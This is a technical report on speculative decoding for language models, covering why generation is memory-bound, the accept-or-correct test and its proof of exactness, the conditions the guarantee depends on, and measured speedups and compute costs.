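# Speculative decoding as a model for provably faithful low-cost inference

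## Background: how language models generate text and why it is expensive

Speculative decoding is a method for generating text from a large language model faster. A small model, the draft model, proposes the next few words. The large model, the target model, then checks them all at once, keeps the words before the first one that fails a random test, and replaces that one. This saves time because the target model can check the words much faster than it can write them itself. It has been proved that, in exact arithmetic, every possible response has the same probability as if the target model had worked alone, whichever draft model is used.

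Most other ways of making a language model cheaper to run come without such a proof. They produce a smaller model that behaves more or less like the original, and only testing can show how closely. If a developer spends months testing a model for dangerous behavior and then releases a compressed version to save money, the tests were run on a different model from the one the public uses. Speculative decoding avoids this problem for at least one kind of saving. It remains to be seen whether other ways of making inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it) cheaper can also come with a guarantee about behavior that someone can check.

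### Tokens, distributions and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Looking back at speculative decoding*, count 12 tokens in the sentence "One small step for man, one giant leap for mankind". From the text so far, the model computes the next-token distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In another of their examples, a model might give "Steven" a probability of 70% and "Quentin" 30% after the words "The most well known movie director is". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. Models that generate text this way are called autoregressive.

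The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt x and the tokens before it:

p(y₁, y₂, …, yₘ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If three tokens in a row have probabilities 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, the model writes that sequence with probability 0.315, the product of the three. Because the probabilities multiply, small changes compound over a long response. If an alteration to the model lowers the probability of every token in a 200-token response by 1% of its value, the probability of the whole response falls to about 13% of what it was, since 0.99^200 ≈ 0.134.

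Operators rarely use the distribution as the model computes it. The most common adjustment is temperature, a positive number T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At T = 0.5 the 70/30 split between "Steven" and "Quentin" sharpens to about 84/16, and at T = 2 it flattens to about 60/40. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, or temperature zero, and it removes chance. It may not find the most probable whole response, because a likely first token can lead to many continuations that are each unlikely. Other settings discard the less probable tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities.

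*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023), the paper that named the method, treats all these settings as ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution. Greedy decoding is then the case in which one token has probability one. This convention allows a single proof to cover every setting. It also means that p, which from here on stands for the target model's distribution, depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. If an operator raises the temperature, p changes, and a guarantee of faithfulness to the new p does not show that the results of tests run at the old temperature still hold.

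### Why generation is slow

Each token needs its own run of the model, or pass, and the passes have to happen one after another because each takes the previous token as input. A pass is slow mainly because of the weights, the numbers that training has fixed and that the hardware must fetch from memory every time. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters at 140 gigabytes when each takes 16 bits. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, fetch less per token.)

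The hardware does very little with each weight once it has arrived. As *LazyWeights* (2026) notes, generating a token takes two arithmetic operations per weight, which at 16 bits comes to one operation per byte. Modern chips could do far more in the time that it takes to read a byte: *PAT* (2025) gives 139 operations for Nvidia's V100 chip and 312 for the newer B200. A standard approximation, which *EfficientRollout* (2026) applies to language models, takes the slower of the two activities as the time for a pass:

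time per pass ≈ max(bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth, operations ÷ arithmetic speed)

Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* works out the first term for an Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip. Reading its full 80 gigabytes of memory at 3.3 terabytes per second takes 24 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 42 tokens per second. Even at the V100's lower ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, the arithmetic for 80 gigabytes of 16-bit weights would take less than 0.2 milliseconds, leaving the arithmetic units idle for the rest of the 24 milliseconds.

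The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose by a factor of 80 between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 17. Reading memory also uses more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit access to off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, and an arithmetic operation on the chip at a few picojoules.

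Memory bandwidth is not the only limit on speed, though. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving a single user on four Nvidia chips. With one of the models and a short context, the L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, reached about 81% of the speed that its memory bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached only 27%. Part of the shortfall is the time that the host processor spends launching the many small programs that make up a pass. When Chen recorded the launches once and replayed them, the H100 ran 1.26 times as fast and the L4 1.03 times. That gain lifts the H100 from 27% to only about 34%, so by this measure launching explains part of its gap but not most of it. The simple formula is therefore a good guide on slow memory and a rough one on the fastest chips. Launching programs, like reading the weights, takes time on every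 pass, so getting more tokens out of a pass reduces the time per token for both.

A language model can process several tokens in one pass if they are already known. All the tokens in a prompt are known in advance, so the hardware processes them together. Ma and Patterson describe this phase as parallel and often limited by arithmetic, whereas the generation that follows is sequential and limited by memory. A model can also process a guess at the continuation in parallel. If something else supplies five candidate tokens, one pass of the large model yields its next-token distribution at each of the five positions and at the position after them. Generating five tokens with the large model alone would take five passes.

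Scoring several guessed tokens in one pass takes about as long as a pass for a single token. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons. The hardware reads the model's weights from memory once per pass, whether the pass handles one token or a handful. It also reads the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier text, only once. When a model is spread over several chips, the messages between them are so small that the time they take depends on latency rather than the amount of data. The two passes take similar time only if the hardware has spare arithmetic capacity. A server that handles many users' requests in one batch already uses some of that capacity, so it has less left for scoring guesses.

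Guesses also have to be quick to produce. Chen and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, which took 14.1 milliseconds per token on 16 of Google's TPU chips. A draft model with 4 billion parameters, built for speed, took 1.8 milliseconds per token on the same hardware, so it could produce nearly eight guesses in the time Chinchilla took to generate one token.

### Two routes to cheaper inference

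If reading weights takes most of the time, an obvious remedy is to read less data. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to roughly 35 gigabytes, but it rounds every weight. Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. One pattern that chips can exploit sets two of every four neighboring weights to zero. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

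The gains can be large, but they depend on the software. In Chen's 2026 measurements on the L4 chip, one 4-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter model cut the time per token from 62.3 to 17.4 milliseconds, close to the fourfold saving expected from its file size. Two other 4-bit versions only reduced it to 45.2 and 59.4 milliseconds.

All three techniques are lossy compression, so they produce a different model with a different next-token distribution. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that quantization and distillation reduce delay "with little to no performance penalty", which is often accurate for average scores on common benchmarks. But average scores are a weak guide to rare behavior, and some compressed models have been less safe than their originals while being nearly as capable.

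The other route, which includes speculative decoding, leaves the weights alone and changes how tokens are drawn from the model. In speculative decoding, the large model still determines the probability of every response, and the draft model affects only how long the response takes. Chen and colleagues point out that operators can combine the two routes by applying speculative decoding to a target model that they have already quantized. The proof still holds, but relative to the quantized model. The original model is the uncompressed one whose behavior the developer tested and wants to preserve, while the target model checks the draft model's tokens and sets the distribution that the output follows. They are often the same model, but when they differ, faithfulness to the target is no evidence of faithfulness to the original.

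### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

To say how much a compressed model differs from its original, one needs a measure of distance between distributions. The most useful here is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes:

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

Responses to a prompt that asks for help with something harmful can be sorted into refusal and compliance. If the original model refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, while the compressed model refuses with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.05, the two models differ by 0.04 on each outcome. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.04. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

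The distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, meaning any set of outcomes. This is useful for safety because if two distributions over complete responses are within 0.04 of each other, no category of dangerous response has become more probable by more than 0.04, and we can know this without listing the dangerous responses. But the distance doesn't distinguish the example's rise in compliance from 1% to 5% from a rise from 50% to 54%. The first is a fivefold increase, and for rare and serious events the factor may matter more than the difference.

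A small distance between two models' next-token distributions can add up to a large distance between their distributions over whole responses. Suppose an altered model has a 1% chance at every position of writing a token that the original never writes, and otherwise behaves identically. The distance between the next-token distributions is 0.01. Over 100 tokens, the chance that at least one such token appears is 63%, so the distance between the distributions over responses is 0.63.

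### From processors to language models

The idea of working ahead on a guess comes from processor design, where it is called speculative execution. When a program reaches a branch whose direction depends on a result that is not ready yet, the processor predicts the direction and continues. A correct prediction saves time. After a wrong one, the processor discards the work and takes the other path, so the program's results are the same either way. The guarantee covers only those results, and discarded work can still leave observable traces, which the Spectre attacks, discovered in 2017, used to extract private data.

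Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018), in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, applied guessing ahead to text generation. They trained additional predictors to guess several tokens beyond the next one, checked the guesses in a single pass of the main model, and kept every guess before the first one that differed from what greedy decoding would have chosen. In one example, the predictors guess "in", "the" and "bus". The main model's top choice after "in the" is "car", so the procedure keeps "in" and "the" and starts again from there. The output is the same as that of greedy decoding, and the method roughly halved the number of passes.

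Checking whether a guess matches the large model's token works only when there is a single right answer. With sampling, the large model could have produced many different tokens, so comparing two random draws rejects good guesses. Leviathan and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 retrospective with two identical models that each pick a number from 1 to 100 with equal probability. Any guess from one could stand in for a draw from the other, but their draws match only 1% of the time.

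Two groups solved the problem independently. Leviathan and colleagues at Google Research released their paper in 2022 and published it at a conference in 2023. Chen and colleagues at DeepMind followed in 2023 and called the method speculative sampling. Their paper swaps the letters p and q; this report always uses p for the target's distribution and q for the draft's. Both groups replace the comparison of tokens with a random test that depends on the probability each model assigns to the drafted token. Leviathan and colleagues reported speedups of 2 to 3 times for translation and summarization on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues reported 2 to 2.5 times on Chinchilla.

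Google has since added the method to AI Overviews in its search engine, and engineers keep refining it. Apple's *Mirror Speculative Decoding* reports speedups of 2.8 to 5.8 times on models with 14 to 66 billion parameters. In *Supercharging LLM inference on Google TPUs*, Yu, Mu and colleagues (2026) claim a threefold speedup for a variant on Google's chips.

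## The accept-or-correct step and its proof

Speculative decoding builds a response in rounds, each of which takes one pass of the target model. In each round, the software first uses the draft model to extend the text so far by γ tokens, drawing each in turn from the draft model's next-token distribution. It stores the drafted tokens x₁, …, xᵧ and the distributions q₁, …, qᵧ they came from.

The target model then processes the whole draft in a single pass, which yields γ + 1 distributions. The first, p₁, is for the token at x₁'s position, p₂ is for the token at x₂'s position given x₁, and so on up to pᵧ₊₁, which is for the token after the complete draft.

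Next the software tests the drafted tokens from left to right. For each token xᵢ it draws a random number r, uniform between 0 and 1, and keeps the token if

r ≤ min(1, pᵢ(xᵢ) / qᵢ(xᵢ))

The acceptance step always accepts a drafted token if the target model gives it at least as much probability as the draft model does. If the draft model gives the token twice as much probability as the target model does, the step accepts it half the time.

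At the first rejection the software stops testing and draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which covers only the tokens that the draft underrates:

residual(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σₓ′ max(0, p(x′) − q(x′))

After rejecting a token, the software discards the rest of the draft, because the draft model generated those tokens, and the target model scored them, in a context that included the rejected one. If it accepts every drafted token, it samples one more from pᵧ₊₁, which the target model has already computed in the same pass. Each round therefore adds between one and γ + 1 tokens, so even a useless draft never increases the number of target passes. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 38-token sentence took nine target passes.

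With greedy decoding, a drafted token is accepted only if it is the target model's top token, and a rejected token is replaced with that top token. The test therefore reduces to the check that Stern and colleagues used in 2018.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for help with something harmful, and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "refuse", "comply" and "hedge". The target model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The draft model, which is much more likely to comply, gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

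| Token | p (target) | q (draft) | Chance of passing the test | Drafted and kept | Added by replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| comply | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| hedge | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In 1,000 runs, the draft proposes "comply" about 300 times, "refuse" 600 times and "hedge" 100 times. The test accepts about 20 of the "comply" proposals, all of the "refuse" proposals and about 80 of the "hedge" proposals, which leaves about 300 rejections. "Refuse" is the only token to which the target gives more probability than the draft does, so the residual distribution puts all its probability on that token and every replacement is "refuse". The totals are about 900 "refuse", 20 "comply" and 80 "hedge", which match the target's proportions.

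### Why one token follows the target's distribution

The result in the example does not depend on the particular numbers used. The system can output any token y in two ways. Either the draft proposes y and the test keeps it, or the test rejects the draft's proposal and the replacement is y.

The draft proposes y with probability q(y), and the test keeps it with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)). If p(y) ≥ q(y), the product is q(y). If p(y) < q(y), it is q(y) · p(y)/q(y) = p(y). In both cases it is the smaller of the two:

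Pr(draft proposes y and test keeps it) = min(p(y), q(y))

Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate, β = Σ min(p(x), q(x)), so a rejection has probability 1 − β. The residual distribution has the same number as its denominator. For every token, max(0, p(x) − q(x)) equals p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), and these differences add up to 1 − β. The two factors cancel:

Pr(rejection, then replacement y) = (1 − β) · [p(y) − min(p(y), q(y))] / (1 − β) = p(y) − min(p(y), q(y))

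The probabilities of the two ways add up to min(p(y), q(y)) + p(y) − min(p(y), q(y)) = p(y), as required. If p and q are identical, the denominator is zero, but nothing fails the test, so the software never needs a replacement.

Drawing the replacement from p instead of the residual distribution would keep the output from following p. The accepted drafts already give "comply" and "hedge" their full probability under p, and a fresh draw from p would give them some of the rejected 30% as well. The output probabilities would be 0.870, 0.026 and 0.104, which makes compliance 30% more frequent than under the target model.

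### From one token to a whole response

The theorem about complete responses follows by induction on length if the system's next token always follows the target model's distribution given the text so far. The empty response has probability one under both procedures. If the first t − 1 tokens have the same probability as under the target model alone, and token t has the target's probability given those tokens, then the product of these two probabilities is the target's probability for all t tokens.

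The proof for one token applies to every drafted token the software tests. The draft model writes all γ tokens before the software tests any of them, and the software tests xᵢ only in rounds in which the earlier tokens passed. This selection doesn't skew xᵢ, because the random numbers that decided the earlier tests are independent of xᵢ. Among all rounds in which a particular sequence x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ has passed, xᵢ still follows qᵢ, and the software tests it with a fresh random number. If the whole draft passes, the extra token comes straight from the target's distribution.

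The boundaries between rounds also vary. One run may produce its first ten tokens in two rounds and another may take six, so the eleventh token can fall anywhere in a round. The next token follows p given the earlier text for each way of dividing that text into rounds, so it also follows p when we average over all the divisions.

Both original papers give the proof for one token and leave these steps to the reader. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) writes out the full argument and checks it in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. It shows that for any length L, the first L tokens have exactly the distribution the target model alone would give them. It adds that the proof does not cover arbitrary stopping rules. The usual rule is harmless, since the end marker is an ordinary token and the software cuts the text there.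 A rule that ended responses at the first rejection after 500 tokens would let the draft model influence their length.

Methods that leave the target's distribution unchanged in this sense are called lossless, though papers sometimes use the word without a proof. Sadalski and colleagues proved exactness for eight published speculative decoders, including five for which it had previously only been claimed.

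A simulation is a weaker check than a proof, but it can reveal a mistake in a program. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) replaces both models with fixed probability tables over 48 tokens and compares about 21,000 tokens from speculative decoding with as many from the target table alone. A chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.029, which passed because it was above the preset threshold of 0.01. This is only mild support. If both methods sampled from the same distribution, a difference at least that large would arise about 3% of the time, and the result would have failed at the 0.05 threshold many researchers use. With greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, the two methods produced identical sequences for all four draft lengths tried.

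### The acceptance rate and the distance between the models

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference. Applying this to every token and adding up turns the acceptance rate into a familiar quantity:

β = Σₓ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)| = 1 − TV(p, q)

In the example, the absolute differences are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.02. Half their sum is 0.30, so the acceptance rate is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The share of drafted tokens that pass therefore estimates how close the two models are, averaged over the contexts where tokens were tested. An operator can get this estimate from live traffic without a separate evaluation.

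Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, extended the identity to whole responses. They assumed that drafting costs nothing, so that the draft model can always run on to the end of the response. The expected number of rejections in a response of T tokens is then the sum of the expected distances at each position:

E[rejections] = Σₜ E[TV(pₜ, qₜ)]

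The average is over contexts drawn from the target's distribution, because the system's output follows that distribution. The formula does not require positions to be independent. In a simulation with 50 tokens and distributions that changed at each step, the formula predicted 16.41 rejections, and the average over several thousand runs converged to that number.

No lossless test can keep more than 70% of the drafts in the example. Any lossless scheme with one drafted token draws a draft X from q and outputs a token Y that follows p. For a given token x, the probability that X and Y both equal x is at most q(x), the probability that X = x, and at most p(x), the probability that Y = x. It is therefore at most min(p(x), q(x)). Summing over all tokens shows that the draft is kept with probability at most Σ min(p(x), q(x)), and the acceptance step reaches this limit.

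Probability theorists call a joint distribution of X and Y with given individual distributions a coupling, and one that makes them agree as often as possible a maximal coupling. Sun, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *SpecTr*, made the connection by treating the acceptance step as a problem of optimal transport, that is, of turning one distribution into another at the least cost. Here the cost is 1 whenever the output differs from the draft and 0 otherwise. (Their formula for the minimum cost actually gives the acceptance rate. The cost is one minus that.)

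Yin and colleagues proved the corresponding result for sequences. No lossless method that accepts or rejects token by token and stops at the first rejection has fewer rejections on average than speculative decoding. To keep more tokens, a designer has to bring the draft closer to the target, judge several tokens together, offer several candidates, or let the output distribution change.

### How it differs from ordinary rejection sampling

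Statisticians have long used rejection sampling to sample from one distribution, p, using draws from another, q. The standard procedure finds M, the largest value of p(x)/q(x). It then draws x from q, keeps it with probability p(x)/(M · q(x)), and draws again if it rejects x. In the example, M is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, so the procedure keeps a draw with overall probability 1/M, or about 0.67.

That is only slightly worse than 0.70, but the rate can fall sharply if the draft gives even one token too little probability. If the draft's probabilities were 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001, the ratio for "hedge" would be 80, and ordinary rejection sampling would accept only one draw in 80. Speculative decoding's acceptance step would still keep 62% of the drafts. If the draft never proposes a token that the target can produce, M is infinite and ordinary rejection sampling fails, while in speculative decoding the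 replacement supplies the missing token.

In rejection sampling, the accepted draws follow p by themselves, so after a failed test one can try again or draw from p directly. In speculative decoding, only the accepted tokens and replacements together follow p. The accepted tokens in the example are 86% "refuse", 3% "comply" and 11% "hedge", so studying a system's behavior from its accepted drafts alone would give a distorted picture.

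### What the theorem requires

The proof does not require q to resemble p. Suppose a draft model is trained to propose "comply" every time, so that q is 0, 1 and 0. The test keeps the proposal with probability 0.02. The other 98% of the time, the software draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which gives "refuse" and "hedge" probabilities in the ratio 90 to 8. The output probabilities are again 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The theorem holds for a malicious draft model, a random one, and one that copies earlier text.

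The conditions concern the surrounding software instead. Apart from exact arithmetic, which real hardware only approximates, and a shared vocabulary, there are four.

The random number in the test must be independent of the draft. Suppose a program reuses the number it used to pick the drafted token, and that it drafts "comply" for numbers below 0.30, "hedge" for numbers from 0.30 to 0.40, and "refuse" for higher ones. Whenever the number is below 0.067, the program drafts "comply" and the token passes the test, so compliance rises from 2% to 6.7%. Likewise, if someone else operates the draft model and can predict the random numbers, they can choose tokens that will pass.

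The distribution p must include the temperature and truncation settings of normal serving. If an operator normally discards tokens with a probability below 5%, the target model never outputs "comply" in the example, but a test that used the raw probabilities would output it 2% of the time. The draft's settings can differ from the target's, as long as q is the draft's distribution after its own settings are applied. Zorel, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Diffusion Is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs*, drafted at a temperature of 0.2 for a target model at 0.7.

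The target model must compute its probabilities from the text the system has produced. After a rejection, the cache still holds intermediate results for the discarded tokens. If the software doesn't remove them, the next pass computes probabilities from a context that includes those tokens.

The last condition is that the drafted token really came from the reported q, and breaking it can cause the most damage.

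#### When the reported probabilities are wrong

Suppose the software still draws with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 but reports 0.88, 0.02 and 0.10. The reported probability for "comply" equals the target's, so the test accepts every "comply" proposal. The output probabilities become 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, and compliance is 15 times as frequent as under the target model. If the draft proposed "comply" every time and the report stayed the same, the system would always comply. The test cannot detect the false report because it compares p only with the reported probability.

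A misreport can be accidental. Suppose a program always drafts the most probable token, "refuse", but reports the draft model's probability for it, 0.60. The test accepts every draft, so the system always refuses. The program should have reported a probability of one, since it never drafts anything else. The test would then keep 90% of the drafts, and the residual distribution would supply "comply" and "hedge" in the right proportions.

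In an ordinary deployment, q can't be misreported, because the operator's own software computes it from the draft model's outputs, draws the token from it and passes the same distribution to the test. If the drafts come from someone else's computer, with probabilities the operator can't check, the operator has to trust that the tokens were drawn from the reported q.

The operator can then ignore the reported probabilities and treat each received token as one that the draft proposes with certainty. The operator keeps a token x with probability p(x) and otherwise draws a replacement from the target's distribution p with x removed. The output follows p however the sender chose the draft, as long as the random numbers are independent. Ignoring the reported probabilities lowers the acceptance rate, from 0.70 to 0.55 in the example.

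Sharing random numbers between the two models can reduce the loss, as in *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025). With a single draft, the software can give every token in the vocabulary a random waiting time, divide each time by the token's probability, and pick the token with the shortest result. It uses the same waiting times for both models, outputs the target's pick, and checks whether the draft's pick matches. Two identical models always agree under this scheme, whereas two independent draws often differ. The output doesn't depend on the draft's probabilities, so misreporting them can't change it. In the example, the paper's lower bound on the acceptance rate is 0.69, close to the maximum of 0.70.

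For some draft models, q is hard to compute. Diffusion language models start from a block of noise or blanks and refine all its tokens over several steps, and many sequences of steps can lead to the same token. Computing the token's overall probability would mean summing over all of them. Zorel and colleagues proved that the software can instead use the distribution from which the draft model finally drew the token, even though that distribution is itself random. The output follows p for each distribution that might have come up, and therefore also on average.

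They state this result for one position, but a block of tokens requires a further condition. Suppose the target's next two tokens are independent fair coin tosses. The draft model draws the second token by a fair coin toss, then copies the result to the first. The software reports the probabilities used to draw them, which are one half for the second token and one for the first. The first token is accepted half the time, and the second is then always accepted too, so the two match. Overall, the two output tokens are equal 75% of the time instead of 50%. For a whole block, each drafted token must follow its reported distribution given all the drafted tokens that precede it in the text, which is how Sadalski and colleagues phrase the assumption. A draft model that writes from left to right meets this condition automatically, but one that fills in later positions first may not.

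### Judging whole blocks and using several drafts

The token-by-token test sometimes rejects drafts that are acceptable as a whole. Suppose the target gives the first of two drafted tokens 0.6 times the draft's probability and the second 1.5 times. The test then rejects the first token and discards both 40% of the time. Block verification tests the tokens jointly and can keep the pair 90% of the time, because the target gives the pair 0.9 times the draft's probability. Block verification needs a modified residual distribution to stay exact, as *Accelerating Speculative Diffusions via Block Verification* (2026) explains. *Greedy Multi-Path Block Verification for Faster Decoding in Speculative Sampling* (2026) proves that no lossless rule for a single sequence of drafted tokens does better than block verification, even if it can also use the probabilities of tokens that the draft didn't choose.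 Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) give another rule for whole sequences, with a proof of exactness, in *Overcoming Joint Intractability with Lossless Hierarchical Speculative Decoding*.

Offering several candidates for the same position also raises the chance that one is accepted, but repeating the original test on each breaks the guarantee. Sun and colleagues give the example of a target that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a draft that always proposes 1. Each copy of the proposal passes half the time, so with two copies the system outputs 1 at least 75% of the time. The simplest fix is to replace p with the residual distribution after each rejection. In this example the residual lies wholly on 0, so the second copy always fails and the output is exact. But the residual covers only tokens that are less probable under the draft than under the target, so later candidates seldom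 pass, as Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *SpecHub*. The best joint rule solves a linear program that grows exponentially with the number of candidates, so practical methods use approximations or restrict which combinations they draft. *Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling* (2024) shows that the best rule always amounts to choosing one candidate by a suitable random rule and then applying the ordinary acceptance step to it, with the distribution of the chosen token in place of q.

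## What speculative decoding saves and what it costs

Speculative decoding never changes the output distribution, but whether it helps depends on which resource the operator is short of. It usually reduces response time and the amount of data the hardware reads from memory. It almost always increases the amount of arithmetic, and a separate draft model takes up additional memory. Quantization, in contrast, reduces both the data read from memory and the memory needed to hold the model.

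### Tokens per round, time and arithmetic

Suppose that each drafted token passes its test with the same probability α, whatever happened to the others. A round always yields one token. It yields a second if the first drafted token passes, which has probability α, a third if the first two pass, which has probability α², and so on up to γ + 1 tokens. Adding these probabilities gives the average yield:

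expected tokens per round = 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, one pass of the target model produces 3.69 tokens on average, compared with one in ordinary decoding. The hardware reads the target's weights and cache once per pass, so this memory traffic per token falls by the same factor. Longer drafts raise the average, but never above 1/(1 − α), which is 5 here.

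Drafting takes time too. Let c be the time for one pass of the draft model divided by the time for one pass of the target. A round then takes as long as γc + 1 target passes, provided that the target can check γ + 1 positions in the time it needs for one:

speedup = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(γc + 1))

If drafting takes no time, the example runs 3.69 times as fast as ordinary decoding. At c = 0.05, the speedup falls to 2.95. Leviathan and colleagues, who derived these formulas, also showed that some draft length gives a speedup whenever α is greater than c.

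The arithmetic is less favorable. The target processes six positions in every round of the example, including those whose tokens the software then throws away. Six positions for 3.69 tokens is 1.63 times the arithmetic of ordinary decoding. If the draft model needs a fraction ĉ of the target's arithmetic per token, the general formula is:

increase in arithmetic = (1 − α)(γĉ + γ + 1) / (1 − α^(γ+1))

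| Per token of output (α = 0.8, γ = 5, free drafting) | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 0.27 |
| Reads of the target's weights | 1 | 0.27 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 1.63 |
| Models held in memory | target | target and draft |

A small gain in speed can require much more computation. At α = 0.8 and c = 0.05, the fastest draft length is eight tokens. It is 5% faster than a length of five, but it raises the target model's arithmetic from 1.63 to 2.08 times that of ordinary decoding.

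### How well the formulas fit

Real acceptance rates vary with the text. Suppose half of a response is predictable and every drafted token there is accepted, while only 60% are accepted in the other half. The average acceptance rate is 80%, but the system spends most of its rounds in the harder half, so it produces 3.41 tokens per round overall instead of the 3.69 it would produce at a uniform 80%.

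*Lossless but Not Free* reports a much larger error. With a draft length of four, its best pair of models produced 2.7 tokens per round, while the formula predicted 1.7. The paper attributes this to acceptance falling with each position in the draft. However, the rate it used in the formula, 43%, is the share of all drafted tokens that were accepted, and that total includes tokens the software discarded untested because an earlier one had failed. The formula needs the share of tested tokens that pass. In that experiment, 66% of rounds kept at least the first drafted token, 48% at least the first two, 35% at least the first three and 24% all four, so 66% to 73% of the tokens tested at each position passed. At the average of these rates, about 70%, the formula gives 2.75 tokens, close to the measurement. Published "acceptance rates" can mean either share, so readers should check which one a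 paper uses before comparing numbers.

The assumption of a constant acceptance rate fails for some draft models. Many recent systems draft with a head (a few extra layers attached to the target model) instead of a separate model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested one for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. The released head had learned mainly to predict one token ahead, but the software reused it for later positions. Acceptance fell from 92% at the first position to 38% at the third. With a constant rate, it would have been at least 78% there.

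Leviathan and colleagues compared the time formula with measurements on T5-XXL. For translation at temperature 1, a draft model with 77 million parameters gave a 2.6-fold speedup, against a predicted 2.3. A draft model with 800 million parameters gave only a 1.4-fold speedup, against a predicted 2.0. The larger draft model had a higher acceptance rate, 71% against 62%, but each of its passes took about five times as long.

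### From the first papers to a laptop

The speedups of two to three times in the first papers were for one request at a time. Leviathan and colleagues measured speedups of 1.4 to 3.4 times, depending on the task, draft model and temperature. Chen and colleagues measured 1.92 times on news summaries and 2.46 times on code, which has many predictable stretches. Their system generated code faster than memory bandwidth would allow with ordinary decoding. They also found that longer drafts made response times more variable, which matters to an operator who has promised a maximum delay.

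*Lossless but Not Free* tested the method on an Apple laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory. The best of five pairings, a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model with a 3-billion-parameter target, ran at 1.61 times the target's normal speed. Three others ran at between a third and about half of their targets' normal speed. In one of these, the draft model took 18.0 milliseconds per token and the target took 13.6, so no acceptance rate could have produced a speedup.

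Checking was also inefficient in all three slow pairings. Their targets were quantized models, and the software that ran them on the laptop's graphics processor handled short drafts one position at a time, rereading the weights for each. With a 7-billion-parameter target, a pass over two tokens took 51 milliseconds and a pass over seven took 219. For nine or more tokens, the software switched to a different routine, and a pass took about 142 milliseconds. The unquantized 3-billion-parameter target ran on other software, which took only 1.2 times as long for five tokens as for one. The speedup therefore depends on software details that have no effect on the proof.

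### Busy servers

A commercial server processes many requests in one batch so that they share each reading of the weights. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) points out that batching therefore competes with speculation for idle arithmetic capacity. On a server whose arithmetic units are already fully busy, speculation with α = 0.8 and γ = 5 would cut tokens per second by about 39%, because each token takes 1.63 times as much arithmetic.

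Liu and colleagues measured how the gain shrinks as batch size grows in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. With a draft head called EAGLE and drafts of three tokens, Llama 3.1 8B solved school math problems 1.73 times as fast as without speculation at a batch size of 1, and 1.21 times as fast at 128. They also tested checking a tree of 21 candidate tokens instead of a single chain of three. At a batch size of 1, the tree raised the speedup of Llama 3 70B on chat from 1.81 to 2.03. At 64, it made generation slower than ordinary decoding on every task they tried, while the chain still gave a small gain.

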